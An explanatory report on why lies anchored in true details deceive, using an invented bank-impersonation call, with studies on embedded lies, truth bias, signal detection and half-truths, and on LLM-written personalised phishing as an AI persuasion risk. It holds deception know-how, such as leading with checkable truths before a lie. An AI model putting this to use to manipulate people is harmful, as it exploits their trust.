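# Why fabrications anchored in true details deceive, and what that means for AI persuasion risk

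## What an anchored fabrication is and how belief in it is measured

An anchored fabrication is a deceptive message that joins one or more true details, called *true anchors*, to a false claim or request. The target recognises the anchors or can check them, and the deceiver hopes this will lead the target to accept the false part too. Fraudsters use the method by telephone and email, and it also appears in political rumour, advertising and ordinary lying. Its use was once limited because somebody had to find the details and write them into each message. Large language models can now do much of that work cheaply for thousands of targets, so the method has become a concern in research on AI persuasion.

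In an invented example, a man telephones a woman and says he is from her bank. He gives her name, the last four digits of her card and a purchase she really made on Saturday, £42.60 at a garden centre. He says someone is trying to empty her account and she should transfer her savings to a "safe account" while the bank deals with it.

| What the caller says | True or false | What he wants it to do |
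|---|---|---|
| Her name | True | Show that the call is meant for her |
| The last four digits of her card | True | Show that he can see the bank's records |
| Saturday's purchase | True | Show that he has her account open in front of him |
| He works for the bank | False | Give him the right to instruct her |
| Someone is emptying her account | False | Give her a reason to act, and quickly |
| A "safe account" will protect her money | False | Get the transfer, which is the purpose of the call |

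The three true items all suggest that the man knows what her bank knows. She must still infer that he is from her bank, and that her bank would ask for what he asks for. Neither inference is sound. Other people can hold the same details. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, criminals who pose as bank staff or police often research the victim first, partly with information from earlier scams and data breaches. Crimestoppers' *Protecting yourself against financial fraud* warns that even someone who knows your mother's maiden name may not be genuine. Banks and the police also never ask customers to move money to protect it from fraud, a rule that Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) states without exceptions. The detail about the garden centre is no evidence that safe accounts exist, and the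 request would be wrong even if the caller did work for the bank.

The example follows a common type of fraud. UK Finance counted 6,016 cases of bank and police impersonation in 2025, with losses of £55.5 million. Cases fell 23% from the year before, though Lloyds received 4% more reports of the same fraud from its customers in the year to June 2026. In these cases, the victims believe the criminal and send the money themselves, so he does not have to break into their accounts.

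In this report, an anchor is a true detail that affects whether the target believes a claim, and it need not be a number. Psychologists also use the word for the anchoring bias, which concerns numerical estimates. Someone who has just seen a high figure tends to guess higher when asked for a price or a distance, even if the figure was irrelevant to the question.

### Four forms

Suppose the caller reads out five recent payments. Four are real, but the fifth, £900 to an electronics shop, never happened. It is an *embedded lie*, a false element inside an account that is otherwise true. The woman can confirm most of the list from memory, and the caller reads the payment she can't confirm in the same tone of voice as the rest.

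A *half-truth* joins a true claim to a false one, often with a word such as "therefore", as in "Thieves have stolen card numbers from a shop you use, therefore your savings are not safe where they are." The theft may be real, but here it is presented as a reason for the false claim, whereas in the list of payments the true and false claims only appeared side by side. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) starts from a dictionary definition, a mixture of truth and falsehood with intent to deceive, but its experiments use a stricter construction. Each test message consists of a premise, the word "therefore" and a conclusion, and either claim may be true or false. One message went from the true premise that sustainable practices can cost businesses money to the false conclusion that sustainability means putting the environment before people. The paper also treats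 a message as untrue when both claims are true and only the "therefore" is false, because the second claim does not follow from the first.

*Selective facts* contain no false statement. Suppose instead that the caller is a real employee of the bank who is selling card insurance, and that the bank would refund any money stolen through the woman's card anyway. He tells her, truthfully, that card theft has gone up and that her garden centre lost customer data last month, but he doesn't mention the refund. She wrongly concludes that she could lose a lot of money, and buys the insurance. Strictly speaking, this falls just outside the definition of an anchored fabrication, because she infers the false claim herself and nobody states it.

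The original call depends on a *pretext*, the invented situation that gives a target a reason to treat a request as legitimate. Here the pretext is that a fraud team is responding to an attack in progress. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, distinguish the pretext from *personalisation*, the details that connect the story to a particular person. The two can vary separately. A fraudster can tell a million strangers the same story about an emptied account without any personal details, or tell it to one woman and mention her card number and her purchases. For their study, a language model wrote emails using four levels of personal information. The first level was only the recipient's employer, and each later level added to the one before: a name and job title, then job responsibilities, then a coworker's name and a project the two shared.

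A pretext can also prepare the victim for doubts. Lloyds reports that some criminals tell victims their bank is involved in the fraud and coach them to lie if a real bank worker asks about the transfer. To a victim who believes this, the worker's question looks like a sign of guilt.

*Phishing* is sending fraudulent messages to many people. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one person, and *vishing* is phishing by telephone, so the bank call is personalised vishing. A single call can use several of the four forms at once, with a false payment among real ones and a "therefore" to connect them to the transfer. The forms are still worth distinguishing because a check that exposes one may miss another. For example, looking up the £900 payment would expose the embedded lie, but the same kind of check would only confirm the insurance salesman's facts.

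### Belief, attitude and action

The simplest way to find out whether people believe a message is to ask them. In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, participants rated how truthful and how honest a post was, each on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Francia and colleagues had people rate from 0 to 100 how convincing an email was. The result is usually a difference between two average ratings. Differences measured on different scales are not directly comparable, so reviewers who combine studies divide each difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread.

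People who rate their belief in a half-truth usually rate it as a whole, so a middling score could come from someone who half believes the false part or from someone who accepts the true part and rejects the rest.

Studies of political persuasion tend to measure attitudes instead, because support for a tax can't be marked right or wrong. Participants might rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message, or researchers might compare readers with a group that saw no message. Researchers report the result in percentage points. If average support goes from 40 to 44, it has risen by 4 points, or 10 percent, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Attitudes can shift even if nobody believes a particular false claim, and a reader who does believe it may not change sides.

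The standard measure for phishing is the *click rate*, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. The rate is only clear if its denominator is stated. If a company sends 1,000 test emails, a filter stops 200 and 40 people click, the click rate is 4% of emails sent and 5% of emails delivered. A click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, because a person may open the page and then type nothing into it. A stated intention to click is even weaker evidence of a loss. The participants in the study by Francia and colleagues knew that they were looking at simulated phishing, and chose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting in a survey where no link worked. This allows a careful comparison of one message with another, but it can't show what the same people would do when they were busy and reading their real email.

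Many studies report the effect on clicks as an *odds ratio*, which readers often mistake for a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50 in 100 people click on a generic message, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. If 75 in 100 click on a tailored message, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3. The odds ratio is therefore 3, but a click is only 1.5 times as likely (75 divided by 50).

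If only 1 person in 100 clicks on a message, an odds ratio of 3 raises that to about 2.9 in 100, so this time the probability nearly triples too. The two ratios are close for rare events and differ more as events become common. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, warns that authors quite often exaggerate effects by reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities, especially when the event happens to more than about a fifth of people. The difference in probability is often easier to picture. It is 25 percentage points in the earlier example and about 2 in this one.

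Some odds ratios do not match the percentages printed beside them, and this need not be an error. When each participant judges several messages, as in the study by Francia and colleagues, researchers may use a model that allows for some people being more likely to click than others. The odds ratio then describes the change in a given person's odds of clicking. For example, if one person clicks on 10% of generic messages and another on 90%, and tailoring triples the odds for each, their rates rise to 25% and 96%. The average rises from 50% to 61%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.5 instead of 3.

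### Discernment and general suspicion

A person who believed nothing would never fall for the fake bank call, but would also hang up on the real bank. A test therefore has to include both scams and real messages to show whether someone has become better at telling them apart or merely more suspicious.

Suppose Ruth and Colin each read 100 scams and 100 real messages and flag the ones they think are scams. A flagged scam is a *hit* and a flagged real message is a *false alarm*. Ruth and Colin perform equally well at first, and then each takes a different training course.

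| | Hits (of 100 scams) | False alarms (of 100 real messages) | Discernment (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before | 50 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Ruth, after | 80 | 5 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Colin, after | 80 | 50 | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Ruth and Colin would get the same mark on a test made up only of scams, and both courses would look like a success. Their false alarms differ because Ruth has improved her *discernment*, while Colin flags more of everything. That is a shift in *response bias*, the general readiness to give one answer rather than the other.

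The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence. The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Discernment is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate). Response bias is *c* = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]. In this table, a positive *c* means reluctance to flag a message, and a negative *c* means readiness to flag one. Colin's *d′* is the same before and after the course.

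Gawronski, Nahon and Ng apply this reasoning to false news in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*. People may accept a falsehood because they cannot tell it from the truth, or because they accept most of what they see. They may also, the paper adds, have a lower threshold for accepting claims that fit what they already believe. Training in how to spot fakes would do little for someone whose problem is the low threshold. Truth bias, the tendency to judge messages true more often than the evidence warrants, is a response bias in this sense. Counting correct answers does not reveal it, because two people can get identical scores when one believes everything and the other nothing, as *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out.

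Whether Colin's new caution is worth having depends partly on his inbox. Out of 1,000 messages with 10 scams among them, he would now catch 8 scams where he used to catch 5, and he would flag 495 real messages where he used to flag 198. Ruth would catch the same 8 and flag about 50 real ones. How far a flag should change anyone's mind follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. *Bayes' rule*, an introduction by Nate Soares (2016), gives the odds form, which fits on one line:

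posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In this inbox, the prior odds that a message is a scam are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Ruth flags 80% of scams and 5% of real messages, so her likelihood ratio is 16. The odds that a message she has flagged is a scam are therefore 16 to 99, or a probability of about 14%. Colin flags 80% of scams and 50% of real messages, so his ratio is 1.6, and a message he has flagged is a scam less than 2% of the time. Before the course he caught fewer scams, but his ratio was 2.5, so his flags were stronger evidence of a scam than they are now.

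The woman on the telephone can assess each true anchor the same way, by asking how many times more likely she would be to hear it from her bank than from a thief. For a card number, the answer depends on who else has it. If a thief could quote it just as readily, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

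## Why lies that are mostly true are hard to detect

Liars tend to keep as much of a story true as they can. *The Effect of Embedded Lies on the Verbal Quality of Statements* (Verigin, 2019) reports a survey of 194 people about how they lie in daily life. Those who considered themselves good liars named embedding lies in true information more often than any other strategy. The paper also cites two experiments by Leins, Fisher and Ross (2013) in which 67% and 86% of the liars based their false account on something that had really happened to them. In another experiment, researchers told 44 mock criminals to give deceptive statements, and more than half said afterwards that over a fifth of their statement was true.

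Lying is easier when the liar can draw on a real event. Verigin gives the example of an arsonist who claims he spent yesterday at the gym. The arsonist describes a visit he really made on another day and lies only about when it happened, so he doesn't have to imagine the changing room or remember later what he imagined.

People who lie in everyday conversation usually say something true as well. Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra (2026), in *A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions*, had 30 Romanian adults keep a diary of their conversations for up to two weeks. The participants reported 223 lies, and 191 of them (86%) came in exchanges where they had also said something true. A single true remark was enough for a lie to be counted this way, whether or not the remark helped the lie. Studies that classify the lie itself can give different results. Cacuci and colleagues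 cite a 2026 survey of college students who told outright falsehoods more often than half-truths or exaggerations. The two findings are compatible, since a completely false sentence can appear in a mostly true conversation.

### How much is true, and how well programs find the rest

In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) measured how much of a deceptive account is true. They recruited just over a thousand people online, most of whom wrote about something that had happened to them in the past two years, from a list of eleven events such as a car accident, a job interview or a speeding fine. Everyone wrote an accurate version and a deceptive one, in random order. In the deceptive version they lied to gain something, such as a larger insurance payment, and they had a chance of winning £50 if experts found the account credible. They then marked the false parts of their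 own text. The study produced 2,088 statements, with each lie matched to a true account of the same event by the same writer.

One writer had been in a car crash. The false version keeps true details such as the dog in the car, the slow traffic and the elderly driver who ignored a stop sign, but adds an injury to the writer's mother. On average, a deceptive statement contained five lies, which took up 32% of its words, so about two thirds was true. Even the lies often had a real source, as the writers traced 46% of them to their own past experience and 15% to things that had happened to other people, and said they had simply imagined 34%. The two-thirds figure is partly a result of the instructions, which told people to alter a real event rather than invent one, so it is little evidence of how often people choose to lie this way.

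Loconte and Kleinberg then trained seven classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to separate the true statements from the deceptive ones. The classifiers were right 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best was Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta that the researchers trained further on these statements. A stronger model might do better, but there was little for any program to learn from. The largest difference across the whole collection was that the true versions referred to other people slightly more often, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

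The researchers also tested a detector from an earlier project. Its accuracy fell from 79% on other collections of true and false statements to 56% on the new ones. It still recognised 76% of the true statements, close to its earlier 81%, but caught only 35% of the deceptive ones, down from 78%. Its discernment (*d′*) therefore fell from about 1.65 to 0.32. Loconte and Kleinberg attribute the drop to the embedded lies, because they think a program that was merely confused by new material would have done worse on the true statements too. That is plausible but not conclusive, since a program that labels most unfamiliar text as true would produce the same pattern. The results for Llama-3-8B offer some further support, because it did slightly better on deceptive statements that contained a larger share of lies. Lies made up 34% of the words in the deceptive statements it classified correctly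 and 29% in those it got wrong.

### Whether true surroundings make a better lie

A lie inside a true story could be hard to detect because it is a better lie. Someone who is remembering a real day might describe the invented part of it more vividly as well. Verigin, Meijer and Vrij (2020), in *Embedding lies into truthful stories does not affect their quality*, tested this with 111 people, who each had to give an alibi for the day of a burglary. The burglary took place between one and three in the afternoon. A third of the participants told the truth about the whole day, a third lied only about those two hours, and a third had instructions to invent the whole day. The researchers gave the liars activities that the truth-tellers had really done, so that all three groups described similar things. They then counted details of place, time and perception, and separately counted the details that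 an investigator could check. Verigin's thesis gives the averages:

| Account | Details, 1–3 pm | Details, whole day | Checkable details, 1–3 pm | Checkable details, whole day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True throughout | 21.2 | 56.5 | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Lie inside a true day | 15.2 | 51.7 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| Invented day | 14.2 | 41.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 |

Lies set in an otherwise true account of a day had about one more detail than lies set in an invented day (15.2 against 14.2), a difference well within chance. The lies set in true days still had fewer details than truthful accounts of the same two hours, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Verigin and colleagues conclude that methods which judge a statement by its details may still work on lies embedded in true accounts.

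However, this method only works if the investigator knows which two hours to examine. Over the whole day, the invented accounts had about 15 fewer details than the true ones, while the accounts with a lie inside them had only about 5 fewer. Someone judging the whole account would therefore find an embedded lie harder to detect, because the difference in detail is only about a third as large.

The experiment could have hidden a real effect, because the people who were supposed to invent the whole day admitted including some truth, which made the two kinds of lie more alike than intended. An earlier experiment in Verigin's thesis, with 144 people, found the opposite result, that lies were more detailed when surrounded by truths than when surrounded by other lies. True surroundings may therefore sometimes improve a lie, but the 2020 result suggests that they help the liar in other ways even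 when they don't.

One reason is that the liar has less to invent and keep consistent, and so makes fewer errors that someone could notice. Suppose each invented detail has a 5% chance of contradicting something the listener knows, independently of the others. A story with 20 invented details then has a 64% chance of at least one contradiction (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only 7 of the 20 are invented and the rest are true, the chance falls to 30%. A careful liar can lower it further by choosing which details to invent. The fake bank caller lies only about things the woman can't check from memory.

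### Why listeners start from belief

People struggle to detect a lie even when they know which part of an account might be false. In another experiment, Verigin gave each of 148 readers one alibi from the burglary study, with the two critical hours highlighted. Half were also told that other evidence had confirmed the rest of the day and instructed to compare the highlighted part with it. Overall, 53% of readers judged the highlighted part correctly, no better than guessing. The comparison made no reliable difference (55% correct with it and 51% without). Readers identified 66% of the lies but also called 59% of the true accounts lies. Knowing that they were playing detectives in a burglary case seems to have made them suspicious.

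Levine, in *Truth Default Theory*, argues that people believe what they are told by default. On this account, they normally accept a message without considering that it might be false. They begin to judge it only after a *trigger*, such as noticing that the speaker has a motive to lie, hearing something they know to be false, or getting a warning from a third party. Even then, they may decide to believe it. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, notes that in typical experiments people seldom judge whether a message is true unless the researcher prompts them.

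If Levine is right, true details should help a deceiver by removing triggers for suspicion. A true detail can't contradict what the listener knows, and it may answer a doubt before the listener has it. The woman would normally wonder who a stranger phoning about money was, but he mentions her own purchase, and the question seems settled.

The evidence for this last step is indirect. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged statements about sexual harassment, and some learned that the speaker had a motive to lie. Knowing this made them less likely to believe the statement, unless it was of high quality. Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) is a checklist that scores quality by features such as the amount of detail and the mention of unexpected complications. Good content can evidently outweigh a trigger for suspicion. But the participants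 couldn't know whether any of the details were true, so the experiment tested the effect of rich detail, not of true detail.

The standard figure for how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 206 research reports covering 24,483 judges. The judges, who had no training or technical aids and did not know the speakers, were right 54% of the time. They correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They believed about 57% of what they heard, in experiments where usually half the messages were lies. Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to help much. *Why Don't People Lie More* reports that viewers who were paid to judge correctly whether people in videos were lying about a news event were still not much better than chance.

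These figures probably understate how often people believe lies in ordinary life. Participants in lie-detection experiments know that some of the speakers are lying, which is already a trigger in Levine's terms, whereas the woman on the telephone has had no such warning.

Even a reason to doubt a statement may not stop it from influencing people. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) found that false statements influenced people who had been told outright that they were false. In the first experiment, 74 students listened to two crime reports, each read by a man and a woman taking turns. One voice gave only true information and the other only false information, and the students knew which was which. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other less serious. The students judged the criminal whose crime sounded worse more harshly, by about half a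 standard deviation. They also misremembered false statements as true more often than true statements as false, and students who made this mistake more often were also more influenced by the false statements in their judgments.

An influential earlier theory, from Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, holds that people first believe whatever they understand and need effort to reject it afterwards. Distraction should therefore make people more credulous, and in Gilbert's experiments it did. In Pantazi's experiment, half of the students had to count verb forms while they listened. This distraction made their memory worse in general but did not increase the influence of the false statements. A second experiment, with 43 people who read the reports in green and red text, had the same result. The truth bias also did not depend on distraction when the reports contained equal numbers of true and false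 statements.

In a fourth experiment, Pantazi and colleagues found that the bias was weaker when the statements came in a list instead of a story. This matters for anchored fabrications because they place the false claim within a connected account. However, nobody was trying to fool the students in these experiments, and some of their errors may reflect familiarity, since they had heard the false statements before and people often take what is familiar to be true. Still, undivided attention and an explicit label did not fully protect them, so concentration alone may not protect a listener.

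Not every setting produces a truth bias. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 people, which found that users of digital media more often reject true information than accept false information. Verigin's readers were also too suspicious in the burglary case. A fraudster therefore has an interest in choosing a setting where people lean strongly towards belief.

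### Whether belief is a sensible starting point

Levine considers the default reasonable because most people are honest most of the time, and communication would break down if everyone questioned everything. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival theory that reaches a similar conclusion. According to this theory, people look for reliable signs of deception, and when they find none, they make an educated guess that the message is honest, because most messages are.

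Believing what people say is reasonable in ordinary conversation. Suppose someone hears 1,000 statements, 10 of which are lies. If she believes them all, she is right 99% of the time. If she judges each one with the average skill that Bond and DePaulo found, she catches about 5 of the lies but rejects nearly 390 true statements, so she is right only 61% of the time.

However, the argument depends on which messages are counted. Unsolicited requests are not a random sample of what people say to each other, because senders choose to make them and a fraudster can make the same request to as many people as he can reach. No real bank makes the "safe account" request, so no caller who makes it is honest, however honest callers are in general. Other unsolicited requests, such as a courier's demand for a small fee, may be honest or fraudulent, and the recipient seldom knows the proportions.

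Being right most of the time is also a poor aim when one kind of mistake loses far more money than the other. UK Finance's figures for bank and police impersonation in 2025 imply an average loss of about £9,200 a case. Suppose that ringing the bank to check would prevent the loss and take ten minutes of the woman's time, which she values at £5. The check is then worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 1,800 (£5 divided by £9,200). If 999 out of 1,000 such callers were honest, she would be right to think that this one probably was, but she should still check, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of fraud is above that threshold.

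The objection explains why people tend to believe what they are told, and it justifies doing so in most conversations, but not when a stranger asks for money. True details make that exception harder to recognize. A caller who knows about Saturday's shopping sounds like the customer's own bank, which the customer has nearly always been right to believe.

### Counting the details that someone could check

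To get round the weakness of human judgment, some investigators count the details in an account that somebody could check. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher introduced this method, the *verifiability approach*, for interviews in 2014. It is based on the idea that liars want to give plenty of detail, because detail sounds honest, but don't want to give the police anything that could prove them wrong, so they offer details that nobody can check. Checkable details include a purchase that left a receipt and, as *Cues to deception* explains, activities that the speaker carried out with a named person or in front of one. "I had lunch with Priya in the canteen and paid by card" contains several, while "I went for a walk and thought about my holiday" contains none. The more checkable details an account contains, the more likely it is to be true.

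*Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* (Deeb, Evans and Vrij, 2023) lists verifiable information among the established signs of a truthful account. Verigin's burglary experiment did not find a clear difference. True accounts had 9.6 verifiable details on average, accounts with a lie inside them had 8.1 and accounts of invented days had 8.0, but these gaps were within chance. Looking for verifiable details works best if interviewers say beforehand that they may check what they hear. Verigin left this warning out because it might have changed what people said, so the experiment was not a full test of the approach.

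Borrowed true details undermine the count whether or not the interviewer gives the warning. The arsonist can name the trainer he spoke to and the friend he met at the gym because he really did meet them there, on a different day. Both details add to his score. If the police ask the trainer whether he knows the man, the trainer will say yes, and only a question about the date would expose the lie.

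A suspect avoids checkable details because a check might expose him, but a telephone fraudster with stolen records wants the woman to check, since every detail he gives her is correct. He would score higher on a simple count of checkable details than an honest caller who gave only a name and a department. The count is useful only if each detail bears on the claim in dispute, and none of the fraudster's details shows who employs him.

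## How a true statement lends belief to a false one

People may believe the fake bank caller's request more readily simply because the details he reads out are right. Barchetti and colleagues came closest to testing this directly in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, where they combined the same true and false claims in different orders.

The researchers started with 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified crops, which 383 undergraduates rated from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They kept statements that the students correctly judged true or false, provided that liberals and conservatives agreed. Then they joined the statements in pairs with "therefore" to make social media posts. Each statement served as a premise in some posts and a conclusion in others, so the choice of statements can't explain a difference between the orders.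 The posts were new, so nobody could have seen the same argument before.

In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post about sustainability and rated its truthfulness and honesty. They then saw a correction and rated the original post again. These are the average ratings out of seven:

| Premise, then conclusion | First rating | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| True, then true | 5.3 | 4.5 |
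| True, then false | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| False, then true | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| False, then false | 4.0 | 3.6 |

At the first rating, posts that opened with a true claim and ended with a false one scored 0.9 points higher than posts with the order reversed, or a little over half a standard deviation. The truth of the second claim made no reliable difference.

Barchetti and colleagues think a true opening makes the writer seem credible and puts readers in an accepting frame of mind, while a false opening does the reverse. They measured neither the writer's perceived credibility nor readers' frame of mind. They also had no posts with a neutral opening, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from true openings raising belief and how much from false openings lowering it. Because the ratings covered the whole post, a true opening could have raised the score without making anyone believe the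 false conclusion.

The second experiment used posts about genetically modified crops and 425 new participants, who also rated how profound they found grand but empty sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". At first, the order of the claims affected only the ratings given by the people least impressed by such sentences, who gave true-then-false posts 3.1 and false-then-true posts 2.2. Everyone else gave all four versions similar ratings, between 3.3 and 4.0.

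Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that people who are easily impressed hardly check whether the opening is true, so its truth can't influence them. People who do check form an opinion of the first claim and carry it over to the second. A half-truth might therefore affect a careful reader more than a careless one. However, even the careful readers rated the true-then-false posts below the middle of the scale, so a true opening made them less sceptical but didn't convince them.

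### A correction that lowered belief in everything

The correction was red text on the original post that pointed out what was wrong with it. Cialdini and colleagues, who invented this method, call it the Poison Parasite Counter. The rebuttal is the "poison", and it becomes a "parasite" when it is attached to the message, because anyone who sees the message again should remember the rebuttal.

In the first experiment, the correction lowered the ratings of all four versions but did not remove the order effect. Ratings fell most, by 0.8 points, for posts in which both claims were true. The researchers counted these posts as untrue too, because of the "therefore", so they wanted some fall. But readers did not get better at telling an all-true post from one with a false conclusion. They rated the all-true posts 0.3 points higher than the others before the correction and 0.1 points lower after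 it. Colin's training course similarly increased suspicion without improving discernment. Some of the fall may not be due to the correction, since the experiment had no group that rated a post twice without seeing a correction.

In the second experiment, the correction made the order effect appear among the people most impressed by empty sentences. They now rated posts with a true opening about 3.5 and posts with a false opening 2.7. The correction did not reliably lower belief in true-then-false posts, the half-truths a deceiver would use, among either the most or the least impressed people.

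These samples are modest for such fine comparisons. The first experiment had about 70 people for each version, and the second had about 35 on average for each combination of version and receptivity. The exact numbers in the second are unclear because its table of results repeats the group sizes of the first. There seems to be no independent replication of either experiment.

### When a familiar part is not enough

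A true detail might also make a false claim more believable because the detail is familiar. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for plain statements (0.41). It almost disappeared (0.10) in studies that asked people to judge whether each statement was true when they first saw it.

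McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, tested whether a familiar phrase has the same effect on a new claim that contains it. Participants first read 40 trivia claims and rated how interesting they were. Later they judged whether each claim on a second list was true or false. Some of these claims were exact repeats, some were completely new, and some combined a phrase from the first list with new material. For example, someone who had read that the Nile flows northwards might later read that the Nile is the longest river in Asia.

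In the first experiment, with 292 people and a ten-minute gap between the lists, participants accepted repeated claims 25 percentage points more often than new ones. They accepted partly familiar claims no more often than new ones, and some slightly less often. Perhaps people still remembered the original claims and noticed the differences. McLennan therefore lengthened the gap to nearly three days in a second experiment with 208 people. The advantage of repeated claims fell to 15 points, but partly familiar claims still had no advantage over new ones.

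People may notice that a claim is easy to read only by comparison with the claims around it, and in the earlier experiments partly familiar claims appeared among both easier and harder ones. In a third experiment, also with 208 people, each participant therefore saw partly familiar claims mixed with either only repeated claims or only new ones. In both cases, participants accepted partly familiar claims about as often as new ones, to within one point. The margin of error still allows for a gain of up to 7 points, about half the effect of repeating the whole claim.

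McLennan's experiments tested familiarity rather than truth. Participants could not tell whether the first claim about the Nile was correct, whereas the woman on the telephone knows that she went to the garden centre. The results count against the idea that any familiar element makes a claim more believable, but a detail that someone knows to be true might still have that effect.

The two main explanations of the illusory truth effect differ on when a true statement should make a false one more believable. According to the first, repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Other things that make reading easier have a similar effect. People find statements more believable in high-contrast colours, and they judge "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies". If ease were all that mattered, a partly familiar claim should have become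 at least slightly more believable.

The second explanation is that a claim feels true when its ideas fit with what a person already knows. *The illusory certainty* gives the example that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey. People may know that California has large birds of prey and that condors are large, so the claim sounds right, although the Andean condor is larger. The same claim about a California sparrow hawk sounds wrong, even though its parts are just as familiar. Similarly, reading about the Nile doesn't connect the Nile with Asia. McLennan's results fit this explanation better.

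Mikell and Powell (2025) provide further evidence for it in *Illusory implications*. They showed people false premises and later asked about other claims that the premises made more or less likely. People who had read that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 became more inclined to believe that it continued during the world wars. Those who had read that no American astronaut had died since 1986 became less inclined to believe, correctly, that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. Ease of processing can't readily explain the second result, because familiarity should only increase belief. The effects were small but appeared in all three experiments, which had 378, 286 and 475 participants. In the last two, the researchers told everyone beforehand that some of the statements were false.

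A true statement should therefore make a false claim most believable when the claim seems to follow from it. A real theft of card numbers suggests that savings might be at risk, whereas a true remark about the Nile would not. But this is probably not the only reason true statements help. Mikell and Powell mention an earlier study by Arkes and colleagues in which people found new statements more believable merely because they had seen others on the same topic. And Barchetti and colleagues describe the claims in their posts as logically unrelated, so the true openings may have worked by improving readers' opinion of the writer.

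### What two confirmed truths are worth

People give more weight to sources they consider credible. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which credible sources changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than other sources did. Someone who doesn't know how credible a source is can reasonably start by checking a few of its claims, and an illustrative calculation shows how much the results should affect their trust in the source.

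Suppose a reliable source is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, and a listener thinks a particular source is equally likely to be either. The source's next claim then has a 72.5% chance of being true, the average of 95% and 50%. The listener checks two claims and finds both true. A reliable source would get both right with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.6, which raises the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 78%.

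| What the listener has found | Chance that the source is reliable | Chance that its next claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 73% |
| One true claim | 66% | 79% |
| Two true claims | 78% | 85% |
| One false claim | 9% | 54% |

Trusting the source more after two true claims is sensible here. A false claim should lower that trust much more than a true one raises it, because reliable sources rarely make mistakes. In the experiments by Barchetti and colleagues, the false openings may therefore have contributed more to the gap than the true ones.

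The calculation assumes that the unreliable source is merely careless. A deceiver who plans to lie only on the third claim will always get the first two right. If every unreliable source were like this, the first two claims would both be true 100% of the time from a deceiver and 90% of the time from a reliable source, so finding them true would lower the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 47%.

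In practice a listener may meet both kinds. Suppose that half of the unreliable sources are careless and the other half are deceivers who always tell two truths and then a lie. Confirming two true claims then raises the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 59%, but the chance that its third claim is true stays at 60%. The check rules out many of the careless sources, so deceivers make up a larger share of those that remain. The listener would therefore be wrong to trust the next claim more, even though the source is more likely to be reliable.

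Experiments on repetition suggest that people take the quality of their sources into account. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (2024) that it is reasonable to believe repeated statements from a source that is usually right. In their experiment with 4,947 people, repetition raised belief much less when most of the statements were false, and most participants in that condition showed no illusory truth effect. Lee, Jung and Hwang found something similar in *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026), which tested 499 people on health and science claims. After a run of false claims, participants called later ones false more often, and their judgments became more accurate.

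However, a false opening does not always make people more careful. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments with nearly 5,500 people in total. Participants who saw many outlandish headlines became more likely to believe milder falsehoods on unrelated subjects, apparently because the milder ones looked reasonable by comparison. Some of the headlines came from various news outlets, so readers had no single source to distrust, whereas each post in Barchetti's experiments made both claims in one sentence. A deceiver might therefore benefit from an outrageous falsehood that appears to come from someone else.

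### Irrelevant detail and plausible stories

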